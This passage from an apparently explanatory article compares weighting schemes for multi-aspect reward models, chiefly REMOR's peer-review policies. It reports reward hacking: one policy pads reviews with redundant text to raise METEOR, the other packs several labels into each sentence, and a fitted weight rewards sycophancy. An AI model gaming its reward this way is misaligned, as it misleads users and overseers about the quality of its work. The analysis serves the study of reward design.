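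The fitted-weight policy's lead on its own reward also comes entirely from METEOR. The other eight aspects, multiplied by their fitted weights, add up to 0.12 for the fitted-weight policy and 0.18 for the equal-weight policy. The equal-weight policy would score higher under the other five of the six sets of weights fitted to people's votes. Under the penalised constrained fit, it would score 2.43 against 1.73. Under the scaled regression, whose weights may not suit unscaled scores, it would lead by only 1.12 to 1.06.

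### Long and redundant reviews

Taechoyotin and Acuna read the reviews and found that those from the fitted-weight policy tended to be too long, redundant and hard to follow as a whole, while the equal-weight policy's comments were direct and concise. They attribute the fitted-weight policy's problems to the large weight on METEOR in its reward, and the arithmetic supports this explanation.

A review is far shorter than the paper it discusses, so it can match only a small share of the paper's words. Suppose a paper has 6,000 words and a review has 300, 240 of which match words in the paper. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.04, and the original METEOR formula gives 0.044 before the penalty for scrambled order. Doubling the review's length at the same match rate raises the score to 0.088. Repeating words raises the score almost as much as adding new content, because a long paper contains many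 copies of the same common words. The researchers note that a perfect METEOR score would require an excessively long review.

The other eight scores fall when a review is padded this way, because each is a share of the review's sentences. For example, a 20-sentence review with the equal-weight policy's average scores might gain a sentence that reuses the paper's vocabulary but has none of the eight labels. With equal weights, the added sentence lowers the reward by about 0.18, because all eight shares fall. With the fitted weights, the lower shares reduce the reward by only 0.008, while METEOR adds 0.015, so the reward rises by about 0.007.

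Equal weights can be exploited in a different way, by writing sentences that fit many labels at once. The equal-weight policy's eight shares add up to 3.85, so its average sentence has nearly four labels, compared with 1.6 for human reviewers. A sentence such as "The method is clearly explained, but the results need more baselines" might count as praise, criticism, methods, results and a suggestion. A reviewer who spends three sentences on one serious flaw in a proof gets a much lower reward per sentence. Neither the fitted nor the equal-weight reward includes a check on whether comments are true.

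Equal weights also didn't fix AI reviewers' tendency to overpraise, the problem that motivated the work. Training with equal weights raised praise by 0.34 and criticism by only 0.08. Both policies wrote about twice as much praise as criticism, whereas the human reviewers wrote more criticism than praise.

### How far to trust the verdict

The researchers judged that the equal-weight policy wrote better reviews, but they knew which policy had written each one. They say blinded experts should check this judgement. Their conclusion about length is still credible, because the reward gives an obvious incentive to pad.

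Before the comparison, they had also favoured the equal-weight reward by using it to select the "high-quality" reviews that both policies learnt to imitate. Imitation raised the equal-weight reward from the human average of 1.65 to 2.35 but left the fitted reward slightly below its human average. A fairer design would have selected examples at random, or used each reward to select the examples for its own policy.

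### Why METEOR got so much weight

METEOR's large weight is partly due to its units. METEOR averages 0.026 in human reviews, while the share of sentences about materials and methods averages 0.558. A score that varies so little needs a large weight to affect the prediction noticeably. In the original regression, METEOR's weight was 58 times as large as that of suggestions. In the scaled version, which largely removed the effect of units, it was still about 8 times as large, and METEOR remained the most important aspect.

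Taechoyotin and Acuna think that people like comments tied closely to the paper and dislike criticism because it seems negative to them. If so, voters reward something different from what reviewing guidelines ask for. The results of the logistic regression are consistent with their view of criticism, but those of the constrained fits to the same votes aren't. There are too few votes to establish even whether criticism helped or hurt a review.

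The votes may also reflect which system wrote a review. On papers from two other conferences, MAMORX's reviews averaged 0.067 on METEOR and 0.054 on criticism, compared with 0.029 and 0.161 for human reviews. According to Taechoyotin and Acuna, people rate reviews from such multi-agent systems well above those from humans or simpler AI systems. If voters liked MAMORX's reviews because they were thorough, a regression would put weight on METEOR and little or none on criticism, even if neither had influenced anyone's vote. Controlling for the author of each review, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu did with the models in PRISM, would help but would require many more than 130 votes.

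METEOR may also be a proxy for length. Goldberg's experiment found that people rate padded reviews higher, so the regression could have picked up a real preference among the contest's reviews, which training then took too far. The scores on the other two conferences fit this explanation. The fitted-weight policy's METEOR there was 0.152, more than twice MAMORX's 0.067, and METEOR made up 92% of its fitted reward. If the contest's reviews had METEOR scores close to those of MAMORX and the human reviews, a weight estimated from them is weak evidence about reviews with so much more overlap.

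I'd expect these explanations to make different predictions if the original voters compared reviews from the two policies without knowing their source.

If the voters preferred the fitted-weight policy's reviews, the reward would have captured their taste, and they would disagree with the researchers. If they preferred the equal-weight policy's reviews, the fitted reward would have failed by their own standard. Training a third policy with the weights that favour criticism would test whether the choice of fit was to blame, and replacing METEOR with a relevance score that ignores length would test whether the formula was.

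### Equal weights again in REM-CTX

The follow-up system kept equal weights. In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same nine scores and added three more, for agreement with descriptions of the paper's figures, agreement with an assessment of its novelty, and correct format. They call equal weighting "a simplifying choice that may be suboptimal" and didn't train a version with fitted weights.

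This time, criticism was the only aspect that declined over the seven passes through the training data. It was negatively correlated with praise, importance, results and discussion, and agreement with the novelty assessment. An equal weight therefore didn't keep criticism from declining, although criticism had risen with the same weight in REMOR.

The correlations are weaker evidence of conflict than they seem, because the researchers computed them across stages of training. If one score falls steadily while another rises, the two are negatively correlated even if they are unrelated. Comparing several reviews of the same paper at one stage would be a better test. Still, a conflict between criticism and praise is plausible when both are measured as shares of the same sentences. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest grouping the aspects in future work.

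REM-CTX had the highest overall quality of the systems tested, but overall quality was again measured as the equal-weight sum of the nine scores it had trained on. The effect of the added scores is also unclear, since agreement with the novelty assessment was 0.56 for the full system and 0.58 for a version without either of the agreement rewards.

### Weights for safety rules

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, compared several weightings on the same set of aspect scores. They had a large Llama model rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and trained smaller models to predict the ratings. Their own method sets the weights from the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale and low when most answers get the same one:

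w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / (sum of exp(−H_j / τ) over all the rules)

H_k is the entropy of rule k, and τ, normally 2, controls how unequal the weights are. A rule that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of 1.61. A rule that gives one rating to 90% of answers and another to the other 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and its weight is about 1.9 times that of the first rule. The method therefore adjusts equal weights fairly gently, and it needs no human judgements.

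The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on RewardBench's safety tasks, for reward models built on two different starting models:

| Weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A single rule, chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Weights learned by a small network | 86.0 | not reported |
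| Entropy-based weights | 88.5 | 83.1 |

Learned weights beat equal weights by only half a point. With the second model, random weights beat equal weights by nearly three points, though this is an average of only three draws. Dawes found that random weights often predict fairly well, but that equal weights normally do better. Here, equal weights may have given too much influence to a few unreliable rules.

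Entropy-based weights did best both times. In the first column, most of their lead over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Among the ten rules, those with higher entropy tended to predict people's choices less accurately, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another.

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why fitting would give high-entropy rules little weight. If a rule doesn't rate the preferred answer higher than the rejected one, its gradient under the Bradley–Terry loss stays near zero, so a weight that starts near zero remains there. This holds for uninformative rules, but a high-entropy rule can be informative. A rule could use all five ratings equally often and still rate the preferred answer higher in every pair. It would have maximum entropy, and fitting would give it a large weight. The link between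 entropy and accuracy is an empirical finding about these safety rules, and the theorem doesn't extend it to other aspects.

Li and colleagues trained no policies, so the experiment measured only how well the rewards predict choices. Rules with widely spread ratings already have the most actual influence. In training, entropy-based weights might also reduce that influence, much as normalising each aspect does.

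### Fitted weights in training

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, trained policies with fitted weights. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of answers on each of twelve principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness, and a separate preference model for each principle learnt to predict its choices. Williams combined the twelve scores in several ways, including a weighted sum with weights fitted to human preferences by logistic regression. Other methods used no fitted weights, such as taking the median or lowest score.

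All of these rules predicted human choices about equally well. Williams then used each one to train GPT-2-medium, a very small model, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the resulting models. The differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. Fitting the weights therefore showed no benefit over a simple median, but a test with a small model and an AI judge may miss a modest benefit.

Williams also collected more than 4,000 ratings from human judges in conversations with two versions of Llama 2. The judges clearly preferred the policy trained with fitted weights on twelve principles to one trained with a single overall preference model. This supports scoring the principles separately, but it can't show whether the weights mattered, because the test didn't include an equal-weight policy.

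The fitted weight for the sycophancy score resembles REMOR's result for criticism. It was the only negative weight, which indicates that the answers people chose were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. Williams notes that a developer could set this weight to zero, or make it positive to discourage sycophancy, without collecting new data. The reward would then predict the recorded choices slightly less well but might still train a better model.

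### Small changes in the weights

In *RUBAS*, a work on training safe agents, the reward combines a helpfulness score with safety scores for the agent's tool use, the inputs it gives to tools and its final response. The researchers compared fixed, hand-chosen weights with weights that a language model generated for each task. Across three models, safety was 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with fixed weights than with generated ones, and the difference in usefulness ranged from −1.0 to +0.8 points. Neither set was fitted to human judgements, and neither weighted all the scores equally.

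Removing a whole aspect had a much larger effect here than switching between two reasonable sets of weights. Removing the score for the final response lowered safety by 12.0 points. Removing the score for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered usefulness by 3.8.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that writes its own rubric before answering. One part of the reward measures how well the answer fits a reference rubric, and the other measures how well it fits the model's own. Changing the ratio of their weights from 5:3 to 1:1 or 3:5 changed performance by at most 1.3%. This is expected, because rewards with such similar weights are highly correlated. REMOR, by contrast, weighted METEOR 867 times as heavily as criticism.

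### Weights that adapt during training

Several recent experiments compare fixed weights with weights that respond to the policy's progress, and their results conflict even for the same method. POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the judge's verdicts vary. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), it raised a policy's average rubric score from 70.0 to 74.7, slightly above the 73.8 reached with the ordinary rubric reward. But in *Rubric Dropout*, on medical prompts unlike those used in training, POW3R trailed the reward with unchanged weights at every checkpoint compared, and its gold score of 27.0% was the lowest of any run. The researchers suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

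*CompoWorld* (2026) shifts weight towards requirements that the policy doesn't yet meet reliably. Late in training, the policy scored about 0.75, compared with 0.70 under equal weights. But the equal-weights run had been 0.05 ahead at the start, so it is hard to tell how much of the final gap is noise.

The weighting can also change the length of a model's answers, even when its scores barely change. The main method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates how difficult each criterion is and uses that estimate in the reward. Policies trained with this method gave shorter answers than those trained with the ordinary reward in all twelve combinations of policy and dataset. The average reduction for each policy ranged from 11% to 48%.

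Selected examples are weaker evidence. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) presents two science questions that policies trained with equal weights got wrong and policies trained with uncertainty-based weights got right. The researchers chose questions on which the methods gave different answers and acknowledge the examples don't establish a general advantage.

### A comparison with human raters

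Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, trained a small T5 model to write counselling reflections, which are short replies that restate what a client has said or draw out its meaning. The reward combined scores for reflection quality, fluency and coherence. Experts rated policies trained with different weightings of these scores.

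One policy used equal weights. Another used DynaOpt, which repeatedly chooses whether to increase one aspect's weight or leave the weights unchanged, then checks whether the scores on a separate set of prompts improve. DynaOpt measures improvement by adding up the gains on the three aspects equally, so it uses unequal weights to pursue a goal that counts the aspects equally. A variant, C-DynaOpt, also uses the current weights and scores to make each choice.

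Two experts in motivational interviewing, the counselling method that the model was imitating, rated 100 reflections from each policy on a three-level scale. The table converts their ratings to a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Equal weights | DynaOpt | C-DynaOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 28.3 | 32.1 | 29.9 |
| Fluency | 60.3 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| Coherence | 62.5 | 63.6 | 63.7 |

DynaOpt's reflections were rated 3.8 points better than those trained with equal weights, but 0.9 points lower on fluency. The automatic scores, averaged over five training runs, showed the same pattern. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, reflection improved by 7.8% with DynaOpt and 4.5% with equal weights, while fluency improved by 7.0% and 8.1%, respectively.

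The experts' ratings can't confirm such a small advantage. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 35 points, the difference between two averages of 100 ratings each has a standard error of about 5 points. The experts also rated outputs from only one training run per method. Reliably detecting a true difference of 4 points would take roughly 1,200 rated outputs from each policy, and several training runs to rule out chance differences between runs.
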